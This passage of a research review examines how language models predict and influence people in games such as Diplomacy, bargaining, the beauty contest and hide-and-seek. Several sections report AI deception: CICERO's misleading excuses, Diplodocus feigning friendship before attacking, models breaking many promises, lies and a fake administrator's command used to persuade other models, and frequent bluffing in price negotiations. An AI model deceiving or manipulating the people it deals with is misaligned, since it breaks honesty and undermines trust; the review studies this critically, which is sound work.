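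Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs and intentions of its own. The silence and the excuse fit this definition better than the North Sea case does, because they formed a recurring pattern and the filter that produced the silence selected messages by their effect on CICERO's prospects. But CICERO didn't need to foresee that the excuse would work. Zijlstra presumes it picked up the phrase from people who wrote it after not replying. Imitation and a filter can produce effective deception without a long-range plan to exploit a particular person's trust.

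Programs can mislead people without words, too. Zijlstra remembers playing Austria in a game without messages, with Diplodocus, the program trained to stay close to human play, as Italy. Diplodocus entered one of his home centres, which players usually treat as an act of war. It then repeatedly supported his units when this had no tactical use, which he took as an offer of friendship. He began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus then launched a crippling attack. The game shows that a program's moves can win over an expert. But it's only one remembered game, and Diplodocus might have made the friendly moves for other reasons and attacked only when the opportunity arose.

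Later researchers have used CICERO's calculations to protect players from deception. When one player asks another for a specific order, the method in *Should I Trust You?* (2025) translates the message into moves and uses CICERO's evaluation of positions to estimate how likely the proposal is to be deceptive. The estimate is based on what the moves would be worth, so the method can work without a detailed picture of the other player's personality.

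### General-purpose models at the board

CICERO was built for Diplomacy alone. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets an off-the-shelf model play the full game without further training. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves and gives the model a private diary. It also tracks whether each player regards the others as allies, enemies or something in between.

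The researchers compared models by having each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The score combined survival, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi-K2 with 40.6, while the small Gemma 3 12B scored 29.4. Larger models generally did better. But between 6 and 14 per cent of orders were invalid, so some of the differences probably reflect how well the models handled the rules.

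Conversation did not clearly help o3, the best player. With conversation, o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance. When Duffy and colleagues removed conversation, the lead grew to 3.1 points, a gap that chance would seldom produce. The other players regarded o3 more warmly than they did Kimi-K2, and the researchers suggest that these good relations made o3 reluctant to attack its allies, in which case a model can be good at making friends without gaining much from it.

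The four models also broke many of their promises, with average rates over eight games each ranging from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi-K2. These rates can't be compared with the 1 or 2 per cent in the CICERO study, which counted broken commitments per message rather than per promise. All four models broke promises of support and joint attack much more often than promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues think the models were starting to weigh how much a promise would limit them, because they were most likely to keep the promises that limited them least.

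Incompetence could also explain some of it. A model can often keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must give exactly the right order. Duffy and colleagues note that general-purpose models rarely give support orders and often get them wrong. The researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so an ally's mistake could look like treachery. Another model did the counting, and its judgements matched those of repeated runs 84 per cent of the time.

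In a separate test of persuasion, the model under study played Turkey, which every other country regarded as an enemy, and had one round of talks to improve relations. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Duffy and colleagues report a success rate of 11 per cent for lies and 31 per cent for a fake administrator's command to obey. All the recipients were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, which had no instructions about such commands, whereas a person would probably just find the command strange.

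None of the opponents in these experiments were human, and Duffy and colleagues list games against people as future work. They also did not score the models' forecasts of other players' orders. They suggest that Kimi-K2's greater restraint against stronger opponents showed sophisticated opponent modelling. But a player in a weaker position may act cautiously without any idea of what its rivals are thinking.

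In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label tactics such as building rapport, apologising and discussing moves in recorded games between people. They then checked whether players who used these tactics gained supply centres. All eight tactics correlated positively with gains, most strongly discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). Talk may therefore matter more among people than it did among copies of CICERO, but the causation could also run the other way, because players who are doing well may have more to discuss and more people eager to talk to them.

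Li and colleagues also gave language models situations from the recorded games and compared the tactics in the models' messages with those people had used. The models negotiated differently from people, and further training on human messages made them better at imitating human style. But a humanlike message could still fail to persuade its recipient, and this comparison can't test persuasion because recorded players can't react to new messages.

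Diplomacy provides good evidence that programs trained on an archive of human games can predict people's orders well enough to gain an advantage, at least in a game where everyone knows the legal moves. The evidence that they can influence people is weaker. In the games where researchers measured it, CICERO changed a person's planned move in about one in nine attempts, compared with about one in five when people tried it with each other.

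## How well do language models read people in bargaining and other simple games?

Negotiating the price of a building takes much less calculation than Diplomacy, and the main thing the buyer doesn't know is the lowest price the seller would accept.

### Bargaining with business students

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. The students received course credit and feedback, and could win money in a lottery. The two sides exchanged up to six rounds of messages, and neither could see the other's instructions.

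Zhu and colleagues scored each side by its share of the gains from the deal. Suppose a seller won't take less than $400,000 for a building, and a buyer will pay at most $500,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $100,000 of gains to divide. At a price of $440,000, the buyer gets $60,000, or 60 per cent of the gains.

In the price exercise, the student always sold and GPT-5 always bought. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3 per cent of the gains over 68 sessions. This is a clear lead over people who had just spent a semester learning to negotiate, but some of it may come from the roles. The study's student pairs negotiated a different scenario, so we don't know how well a student would have done as the buyer.

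In half of the sessions, GPT-5 had two extra modules, one to help it track the negotiation and infer the student's preferences and another to help it plan. Its share was not significantly higher with the modules, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that the advantage came from the model itself. GPT-5 may already infer preferences without prompting, or doing so may help little when price is the only issue.

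Understanding the other side matters more when a deal covers several issues. If a job candidate cares mostly about the start date and the recruiter mostly about salary, both gain when the candidate accepts less pay to get the date they want. To find this trade, at least one of them has to learn what the other cares about. In 40 sessions over a job offer, GPT-5 with both modules took 46.2 per cent of the gains and the students 53.8 per cent, a difference that could be chance. These students had just been coached on trading concessions across issues, did the exercise at home and could be on either side of the deal, so the change from the first result may have little to do with the number of issues.

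We can't tell from the shares whether GPT-5 worked out the students' priorities. A negotiator can get half the gains from a deal that misses every useful trade, and can learn the other side's priorities just by asking. A more direct test would be to interrupt the negotiation, ask the model to rank the other side's priorities, and compare its ranking with that side's private instructions.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the greatest possible joint gain pairs of students and pairs of models achieved in a similar job negotiation. The 23 pairs of students averaged 87 per cent. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent without the modules, while two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 per cent without them and 90 per cent with them. GPT-5 is therefore good at finding efficient deals when its counterpart reasons as it does. Comparisons of models and people in the same bargaining scenario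 are still rare, according to *LLM Rationalis?* (2025).

### What else can produce a good deal?

A buyer can do well by following a rule that involves no forecast of the seller at all. In the example of the building, suppose the seller opens at $520,000 and keeps lowering the price until the two offers meet. Three simple rules would give the buyer the following results:

| Buyer's rule | Final price | Buyer's share of the gains |
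|---|---|---|
| Open at $380,000 and match each concession | $450,000 | 50% |
| Open at $360,000 and match each concession | $440,000 | 60% |
| Open at $380,000 and concede half as much as the seller | $426,667 | 73% |

The second rule earns almost exactly what GPT-5 averaged against the students. Nothing suggests that GPT-5 followed such a rule, but its average share is consistent with it doing so.

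The third rule works only if the seller gives in faster than the buyer. Holding out takes patience, and a program may have an advantage because it has no other demands on its time, while a student may want to finish the exercise.

The second rule exploits anchoring, the tendency of the first number mentioned to pull later judgements towards it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Lou and colleagues that language models were highly susceptible to anchoring too, and that asking them to reason step by step was not enough to prevent it. A person could therefore try an extreme opening offer against a model without knowing much about how it works.

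Bluffing can help too. When Zhu and colleagues had different models negotiate with each other, the models that lied more than their counterparts tended to get slightly more of the gains. Many models also lied more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate, as judged by another model, rose from 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues to 50 per cent in those over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because arguments about price rely on claims the other side can't check, such as having a rival offer. The same bluff can work on many different people, so its success is weak evidence of how well the bluffer understood the person who fell for it.

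A negotiator's style may also be set before the negotiation begins. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which entrants submitted prompts and the resulting agents negotiated with each other. Warmer agents reached more deals. Agents whose prompts put more emphasis on dominance tended to get more value from the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on the other outcomes. An agent told to be assertive may be assertive with every counterpart, so the competition is informative about which instructions work well against other models, but much less informative about whether an agent can read its counterpart, let alone a human one.

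*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tries to separate strategy from habits acquired in training. Models played a buyer and a supplier in 720 negotiations over goods that would resell for $60 and another 720 over goods that would resell for $120. The reasoning was that a strategic buyer would bargain harder when there was more money to divide, while a buyer acting from habit would get about the same percentage. At the higher price, GPT-5.2's share as a buyer stayed fairly stable, while the shares of two smaller models rose. GPT-5.2 also left more for the supplier than the smaller models did.

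The stable share is weak evidence of habit, because two strategic players with equal bargaining power might split the gains equally no matter how large the gains are. But the result shows that a more capable model doesn't necessarily get a better deal for the side it represents. A fair split could come from understanding the counterpart well, from preferring fairness, or from both.

A player can also trade well without resembling a person. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), several players traded chips over nine turns. GPT-4o did about as well as people, and each achieved between 54 and 69 per cent of the possible joint gains. Agents that used Bayesian statistics achieved 74 to 80 per cent.

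### Repeated games with human partners

In a repeated game, a player can learn from the other player's earlier moves. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game. In each round, both players choose between football and ballet. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the points are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

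People often solve this game by taking turns. Over ten rounds, two players who alternate perfectly earn 85 points each. When GPT-4 faced a scripted partner that alternated, it chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. That gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35.

When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it correctly predicted the alternation from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it was only watching the game. GPT-4 also began to alternate its own moves from round 5 when they had it predict the partner's move and consider the possible outcomes before choosing.

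They then tested this prompt with 195 people recruited online, who earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 depending on their points. Each person played ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The instructions said the partner might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4, with or without the prediction prompt.

In the Battle of the Sexes, prompting GPT-4 to predict the other player's move first led to more successful coordination and higher scores for the human players, who were also more likely to think their partner was human. These results don't show how accurately GPT-4 predicted people's moves, since thinking about the other player may simply have made it more willing to take turns.

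In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this game, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but did not significantly change people's scores. In earlier games, GPT-4 had played against a script that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection, which made it look unforgiving. To check whether it had misread its partner, Akata and colleagues told it in advance what the script would do. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earned it the most points. A player that keeps defecting may therefore have understood its partner's offer to cooperate and preferred to exploit it.

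GPT-4 is several generations old, so these results don't show how a current model would play. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports a related problem in Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are also dated. Four players each received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and could put any number into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 to each player, so a player lost 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, while the group as a whole received 1.6. In earlier experiments, people began by contributing about half of their tokens and then gave less and less. The models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

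Teo concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs about others during the game. But the models were playing with copies of themselves. People's contributions tend to fall partly because some players give little and others respond by giving less. If nobody in a group cuts back, even a player who watches the others closely has no reason to give less. The models clearly failed to reproduce what people do, but their level contributions don't by themselves show that they ignored their partners.

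### Do models expect people to be too rational?

An even chance of winning $100 is worth $50 on average, but many people would rather take $40 for certain. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions of choices like this with recorded human choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when it reasoned step by step, predicted that people would choose between gambles far more rationally than they did. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. When asked to predict how monkeys would choose, GPT-4o gave answers that were less rational and closer to what people had done.

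The predictions were still better than the rule, which can serve as a naive baseline. GPT-4o's reasoned predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with people's choices, compared with 0.48 for the rule, and a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.26. The model had learned something about how people depart from the rational choice, but it underestimated how much they do.

With GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning raised the correlation with human choices from 0.60 to 0.64 but also raised the mean squared error from 0.14 to 0.16. Without reasoning, the model had answered each problem many times, and its answers could be split between the two gambles, as people's were. With reasoning, it gave one definite answer to each problem, and predicting that everyone will choose the same gamble increases the error when people disagree.

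People make a similar mistake about each other, reasoning as if others choose rationally. In another test, Liu and colleagues showed models pairs of choices that someone had made between groups of sweets, and asked which choice was the stronger sign that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges. Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict the choices between gambles, so their results don't show that models predict them less well than people do.

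Bargainers can lose money by overestimating how rational the other side is. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below about 30 per cent of the sum, as Teo (2026) notes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, although a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. A proposer who expected pure self-interest would therefore offer very little and often end up with nothing.

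Language models may avoid this loss without predicting it. Teo's survey of 15 comparisons with people suggests that models tend to offer more equal splits than people do, though most of the comparisons used older models and the survey relied largely on abstracts. A model that offers half by default will rarely be refused, but its success would not show that it can predict how people respond to an insulting offer.

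### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The beauty contest is a game about predicting a group. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the average is 36, the target is 24.

Someone who expects others to pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses two-thirds of that, which is 33. Someone who expects the others to reason this way guesses 22. Further steps give 15, then 10, and eventually 0. If everyone guesses 0, nobody can gain by changing their guess, so perfectly rational players would choose 0 if they all knew that the others were perfectly rational too. But if people average 36, the target is 24, and a guess of 22 beats a guess of 0.

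In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues described 16 versions of the game to five models and collected 50 answers from each model per version. The models did not play against live people, and the prompt mentioned no prize. For the following four versions, each with 18 players, the target is the guess that would have won, based on human averages from earlier experiments. It ignores the small effect of the model's own guess on the average.

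| Fraction and opponents | People's average | Target | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half; undergraduates | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds; undergraduates | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Two-thirds; first-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
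| Two-thirds; game theory conference audience | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Most of the models' average guesses are lower than people's, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models regard their competitors as more sophisticated than human players do. That may be true, but it doesn't mean the models are wrong about people. The target is below the group's average guess, so a player who predicts the group perfectly also guesses below that average.

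Eleven of the models' 20 averages are below their targets and nine are above. Llama 4 Maverick's average of 2.8 against undergraduates fits the criticism that models overestimate people's rationality, since it would make sense only if the undergraduates averaged about 4. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake with the conference audience. Its average of 20.5 would be right for a group averaging 31, but the audience averaged 19.

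GPT-4o's good result in the second row may be partly luck, because its average rose only from 20.4 to 22.0 when the fraction changed from a half to two-thirds, while the target rose from 13.5 to 24.5. When Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, GPT-4o mini's average in the same version rose from 22.2 to 33.5, which is close to what people guess and too high to win. The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so a model might have been imitating a typical student instead of trying to beat one.

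All five models adjusted their choices in the right direction when the prompt described their opponents. With 24 players and a fraction of two-thirds, GPT-4o chose 30.4 on average against people who had scored low on a test of reflective thinking and 8.6 against people who had scored high. High scorers did choose lower numbers in the original experiment. In most conflicts, however, a player has to work out what kind of opponent they face from the opponent's behaviour.

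A low guess doesn't always reflect deep reasoning, either. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 0 and 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, so 0 is closer. A player can therefore choose 0 without predicting anything about the opponent. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the models' explanations, and by its classification none identified this. Against first-year students, the models' average guesses were between 19 and 26.

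### Newer models and people who know they face one

The evidence on whether newer models still overestimate people's rationality is indirect. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave many models experiments designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models answered more like people when the task was about preferences, but large advanced models often gave rational answers when it was about beliefs. However, these were the models' own answers rather than predictions of what people would say, and a model that reasons correctly about probabilities could still predict that people won't.

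The benchmark *BehaviorBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct test because it has models play the beauty contest against records of real human play. A model has to beat the group, so being more rational than people does not help by itself. But because the human play was already recorded, the people can't respond to the model or take into account that they are facing one.

People play differently when they know their opponent is a language model. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in which participants guessed significantly lower numbers in the beauty contest against language models than against other people, because they expected the models to be rational and cooperative. A model that had learned perfectly from records of people playing each other would therefore guess too high against people who knew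 they were playing a model.

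## Can a language model play well without knowing what its opponent believes?

People who guess lower against a language model do so because of what they believe about it, and a model that knew their beliefs could adjust its own guess. But in many games, a player can do well with only a rough idea of what the opponent will do, or with no idea.

In hide-and-seek, suppose that the hider goes left with probability 0.7. A match wins the seeker 1 point and a miss costs 1 point. Choosing left then earns 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4 points a round on average, and choosing right earns −0.4. Four possible forecasts would have these results:

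| Forecast of "left" | Squared error | Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | Left | +0.4 |
| 0.51 | 0.036 | Left | +0.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.044 | Right | −0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.063 | Left | +0.4 |

A forecast of 0.51 earns the same payoff as a perfect one, and a less accurate forecast can even earn more than a more accurate one. The forecast of 0.95 is further from the truth than 0.49 or a constant guess of 0.5, but it leads to the right choice and 0.49 doesn't.

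### Opponents whose beliefs are on record

To score language models' forecasts and beliefs separately from their payoffs, Xie and colleagues had the models play repeated hide-and-seek against six algorithms. Three of the algorithms follow simple rules, such as win-stay/lose-shift, which keeps its action after a win and switches after a loss. The other three form beliefs about the player they face. ToM0 estimates how likely the player is to choose each action. ToM1 and ToM2 allow for a player who is also learning about them, and ToM2 reasons one level deeper than ToM1.

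Suppose such an opponent is hiding and believes the seeker will look left with probability 0.8. It will tend to hide on the right, so a seeker who knew this belief would look right. The simulator records both the opponent's belief and the probability of its next action, so the researchers can compare a model's answers with either.

Each condition had 20 matches of 50 rounds, so a match score could range from −50 to +50. A player who tosses a coin every round averages 0 against any opponent. Qwen2.5 models did worse against ToM2. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter model averaged −13.0 and −16.1. A player can lose this steadily only if its moves are predictable, so the larger model was apparently easier to predict.

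More reasoning didn't reliably help either. The open model gpt-oss-20b averaged −1.6, −3.0 and −2.3 as hider at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Gemma 4, with reasoning switched on, scored +43.9 as hider against win-stay/lose-shift but −1.8 against ToM2, indistinguishable from tossing a coin. Win-stay/lose-shift has no beliefs to think about, so a player can win nearly every round against it just by spotting its switching rule.

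Some prompts required the model to write down the opponent's strategy, its next action and the best reply before choosing. This raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against ToM2 by 9.0 points (95 per cent interval 3.9 to 14.1), but its gain of 1.7 points as seeker could have been chance. With Qwen2.5-32B, such prompts lowered the score against win-stay/lose-shift by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The hider's instructions for the open models were confusingly worded in places, but that can't explain the seeker's loss. Asking for a prediction first had helped GPT-4 coordinate with people, but it doesn't help every model in every game.

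### Better play without good forecasts

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded matches, labelling each decision with the action that would have won the round. Against ToM2, the untrained model had averaged −13.5 when seeking and −14.4 when hiding. After training, its averages were +2.3 and −1.2.

Training raised the model's win rate from about 36 per cent of rounds to 52 per cent as seeker and 49 per cent as hider. That is a large improvement, but choosing at random would win half the rounds. The training may have taught the model something about ToM2, or it may only have made the model harder to predict. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider, so the improvement did not carry over to a new opponent in both roles.

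The researchers separately tested the forecasts of a version of the model trained to write out its prediction as well as its action. This version had also improved in live play. On six recorded matches of ten rounds, training reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.168 to 0.131, but always forecasting 50 per cent would have given an error of 0.052. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs were also less accurate than a constant answer, with an error of 0.016 against 0.011.

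The test may make the forecasts look worse than they were. The researchers calculated each probability from the weight the model gave to the two possible answers instead of asking the model for one, and a model can put nearly all its weight on one answer without being that sure. An extreme forecast can also score worse than a constant forecast and still lead to the right choice, as the 0.95 forecast in the table shows. But within matches, the forecasts also tended to fall when the true probability rose, which overconfidence alone can't explain.

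In another experiment, Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B for accurate forecasts and consistent answers. Before training, the model had often failed to choose the best reply to its own prediction. Afterwards, its prediction, best action and final action agreed with one another more than 99 per cent of the time. But the forecasts it acted on were worse than a constant forecast, with a mean squared error of 0.117 on new matches compared with 0.078.

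### Using a belief and inferring one

Training on the opponents' true action probabilities worked much better, as long as the prompt also described the opponent. When the prompt gave the type and settings of the opponent's algorithm, the error of Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts fell from 0.081 to 0.010, well below the constant's 0.059. On new matches, the trained model's error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it.

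The researchers then continued the training in two ways. One version was always given the description, while the other was given it in only half of the examples. When both had to forecast from history alone, the second version's error was 0.034 and the first's was 0.049. Training on some examples without the description therefore helped overall. The second version forecast ToM1 and ToM2 better than the first but ToM0 worse, and for ToM2 it may still have been no better than a constant forecast.

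The researchers tested GPT-5.4 to see whether a stronger model had the same difficulty. When given an opponent's exact rules, it could apply them round after round, and its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 cases.

GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had only the history. Over 24 recorded matches, its forecasts had an error of about 0.06, whether or not it also reported the opponent's belief. Its belief reports had an error of 0.027, while guessing the same value every time would have given an error of 0.013. The square roots of these two errors give a typical miss of about 16 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 11 for the constant guess. The constant guess is hard to beat because these opponents' beliefs usually stay fairly close to 50 per cent.

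The histories contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted from them. A predictor that the researchers trained on similar matches achieved a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations. The predictor had an advantage, though, because it had been trained on these kinds of opponent, while GPT-5.4 had no special training.

Finally, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief. In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, it chose the best action 36 times (66.7 per cent) when it used its own estimate of the belief and 52 times (96.3 per cent) when it used the true one. Beliefs taken from other matches led to clearly worse choices than true ones, so GPT-5.4 benefited from the belief being correct and not merely from being given a number.

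However, a seeker who learns that the hider expects a search on the left can easily infer that it should look right, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule could make use of the belief. Working out the belief from the opponent's behaviour is harder, and real adversaries seldom announce what they expect.

These results come from a preprint about one game with two actions. Some of the main comparisons rest on six matches, and the researchers ran the forecast training only once for each version, so another run might turn out differently. The opponents were algorithms. People may be harder to read because their beliefs don't follow a known update rule, or easier because they talk and have more in common with the text that language models learned from.

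### Does the gap appear in richer games?

Card games show a similar gap between using information and inferring it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes software that generates new two-player betting games, so a model can't have memorised the solution. In one experiment, language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of these games, and the software played those strategies against other models. On the same deals, players won 0.72 more chips a game when they could read the opponent's strategy than when they couldn't (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 1.30).

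For five of the games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each strategy. They scored the players from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| Player | Opponent's strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores just above 1 reflect luck in the sample of deals. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exploited the disclosed strategies almost perfectly. Llama, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from them in these five games, so some models lack the skill to use information about an opponent.

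The hidden condition is a poor test of inference, though, because each match was a single deal and the models remembered nothing from earlier matches. Even an excellent judge of opponents could learn little from a few bets. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test whether a model could work out its opponent over repeated play.

In a wargame, knowing more about the opponent was less useful to the models. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *WGSR-Bench*, wrote questions based on recorded battles from MiaoSuan, a platform where people and AI programs fight simulated engagements. One set of questions showed part of a player's record and asked about the player's character, such as whether they sought risk or preferred quick rewards. Another set stated these traits and asked which action the player would probably take next. The following scores are simple averages over the four traits in the test:

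| Participant | Inferring traits | Predicting actions from traits |
|---|---|---|
| People without expert training | 77 | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57 | 40 |
| Qwen3 | 53 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 51 | 42 |

People did slightly better when they knew the commander's traits, while the models did worse. GPT-5.4, by contrast, chose far better once it had its opponent's true belief, but that belief concerned the very next round of a game with two actions. It takes many steps to get from knowing that a commander likes risk to predicting which unit will move where. The models may have misunderstood the battle rather than the commander. In another part of the benchmark, which tested analysis of the battlefield, the best model scored 37.5 and people scored 85.9, although the models tested there were different.

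The two columns are also hard to compare, because guessing would score lower on the questions about actions if they offered more possible answers than those about traits. Even a high score can mislead. DeepSeek R1 scored 84 at recognising players who preferred long-term rewards, above the 73 of people without expert training, but only 45 at recognising those who preferred short-term ones. A model that tends to call everyone a long-term planner would show the same pattern. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

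### Do stated reasons show that a forecast guided the move?

Language models often explain their moves by describing their opponents. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected nearly 32,000 such explanations from seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Small models from OpenAI and Google played each other and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined them in one tournament. After each round, a match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending. After each of a tournament's first four phases, high-scoring strategies gained places in the population and low-scoring ones lost them.

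A Gemini Flash model and Claude 3 Haiku, which was itself one of the players, classified a tenth of the explanations. They agreed that about three quarters of those from OpenAI's and Google's models discussed the opponent. They disagreed about another 424 explanations, mostly because the Gemini classifier required a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, while the Claude classifier accepted any reason based on past moves. The Claude classifier would accept "They defected, so I will defect", for example, which doesn't predict what the opponent will do.

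Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models' explanations are part of how they decide. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when their explanation discussed the opponent and never when it didn't. Gemini retaliated 97 per cent of the time when its explanation discussed the opponent and 85 per cent when it didn't.

"Never" covers only about 23 moves here, and the correlation has a simpler explanation. A model about to retaliate will probably mention the defection it is retaliating against. The defection could then cause both the move and the remark about the opponent, without the model predicting the opponent's next move.

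Payne and Alloui-Cros also note that the models write the explanation before choosing the move, in the same response. One of Gemini's mistakes supports their view that the explanation matters. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost always defected. In one match, however, it cooperated, apparently because it had written that it expected four rounds, when the correct figure was 1.33.

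This mistake was about the length of the match, and the evidence about forecasts of the opponent is more mixed. In one match, Gemini noticed that its opponent alternated between cooperating and defecting, and correctly predicted a defection. It then defected, but explained that defecting would score higher whatever the opponent did, so by its own account the forecast made no difference. An OpenAI model facing a program that chose its moves at random saw "some willingness to cooperate" in them and decided to cooperate. This baseless forecast does seem to have guided the model's move.

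A forecast can improve a player's results only if different opponents call for different moves. In these tournaments, each player earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player nothing. Ignoring the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds, two fixed strategies would earn the following in an average match:

| Chance of ending after each round | Opponent | Always cooperate | Always defect |
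|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 |
| 10% | Random | 15 | 30 |
| 75% | Tit-for-tat | 4 | 5.3 |
| 75% | Random | 2 | 4 |

A player has to know which of the two opponents it faces in long matches, but not in very short ones, where defecting scores more against both. Gemini did best in the short matches, where its copies finished with 16 of the 24 places. It discussed its opponent in only 44 of 147 classified explanations there, far less often than in the other tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as further evidence of strategic thinking, because an opponent's character matters less when the match is nearly over. That is reasonable, but it also means that Gemini's biggest win depended little on working out what its opponents were like.

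Identifying an opponent's strategy was more of an advantage in the tournament where the newer models played long matches. The winner was a short program that tracked the odds that its opponent was following each of four simple strategies and played the best response to the most likely one. It finished with seven places, GPT-4o mini with three and Gemini 2.5 Flash with two. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so the exact order may be partly luck.

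They also did not check the predictions in the explanations against the opponents' next moves. A stronger test would be to replace a model's forecast with a different one and see whether its move changed. Xie and colleagues did something similar when they replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of a belief. In a later tournament of simulated nuclear crises, Payne at least made the models state a forecast that he could score.

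Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model rate the reasoning behind 9,778 moves in the card games, then checked whether the ratings were linked to winnings. More reasoning about a player's own cards was associated with higher winnings in games where those cards were especially informative, as was more planning ahead in games that rewarded it. More reasoning about the opponent was not associated with higher winnings, even in games where the best move depended heavily on who the opponent was. Four models from three companies rated a smaller sample, and the ratings from each showed the same pattern. A model had only a single deal to go on, so its reasoning about the opponent may have been little more than a guess.

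### Playing well against anyone

A player can also do without a forecast by following a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, such as choosing at random with equal odds in rock-paper-scissors. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated such equilibrium strategies for 27 of their 50 main card games and had ten models play against them, with each model playing both sides of every deal. The five strongest models lost an average of 0.004 chips a deal, well within the margin of error of breaking even, while the three weakest lost 0.88. No player can do better than break even against an equilibrium strategy in the long run, so the strongest models played these games about as well as possible against a perfect opponent.

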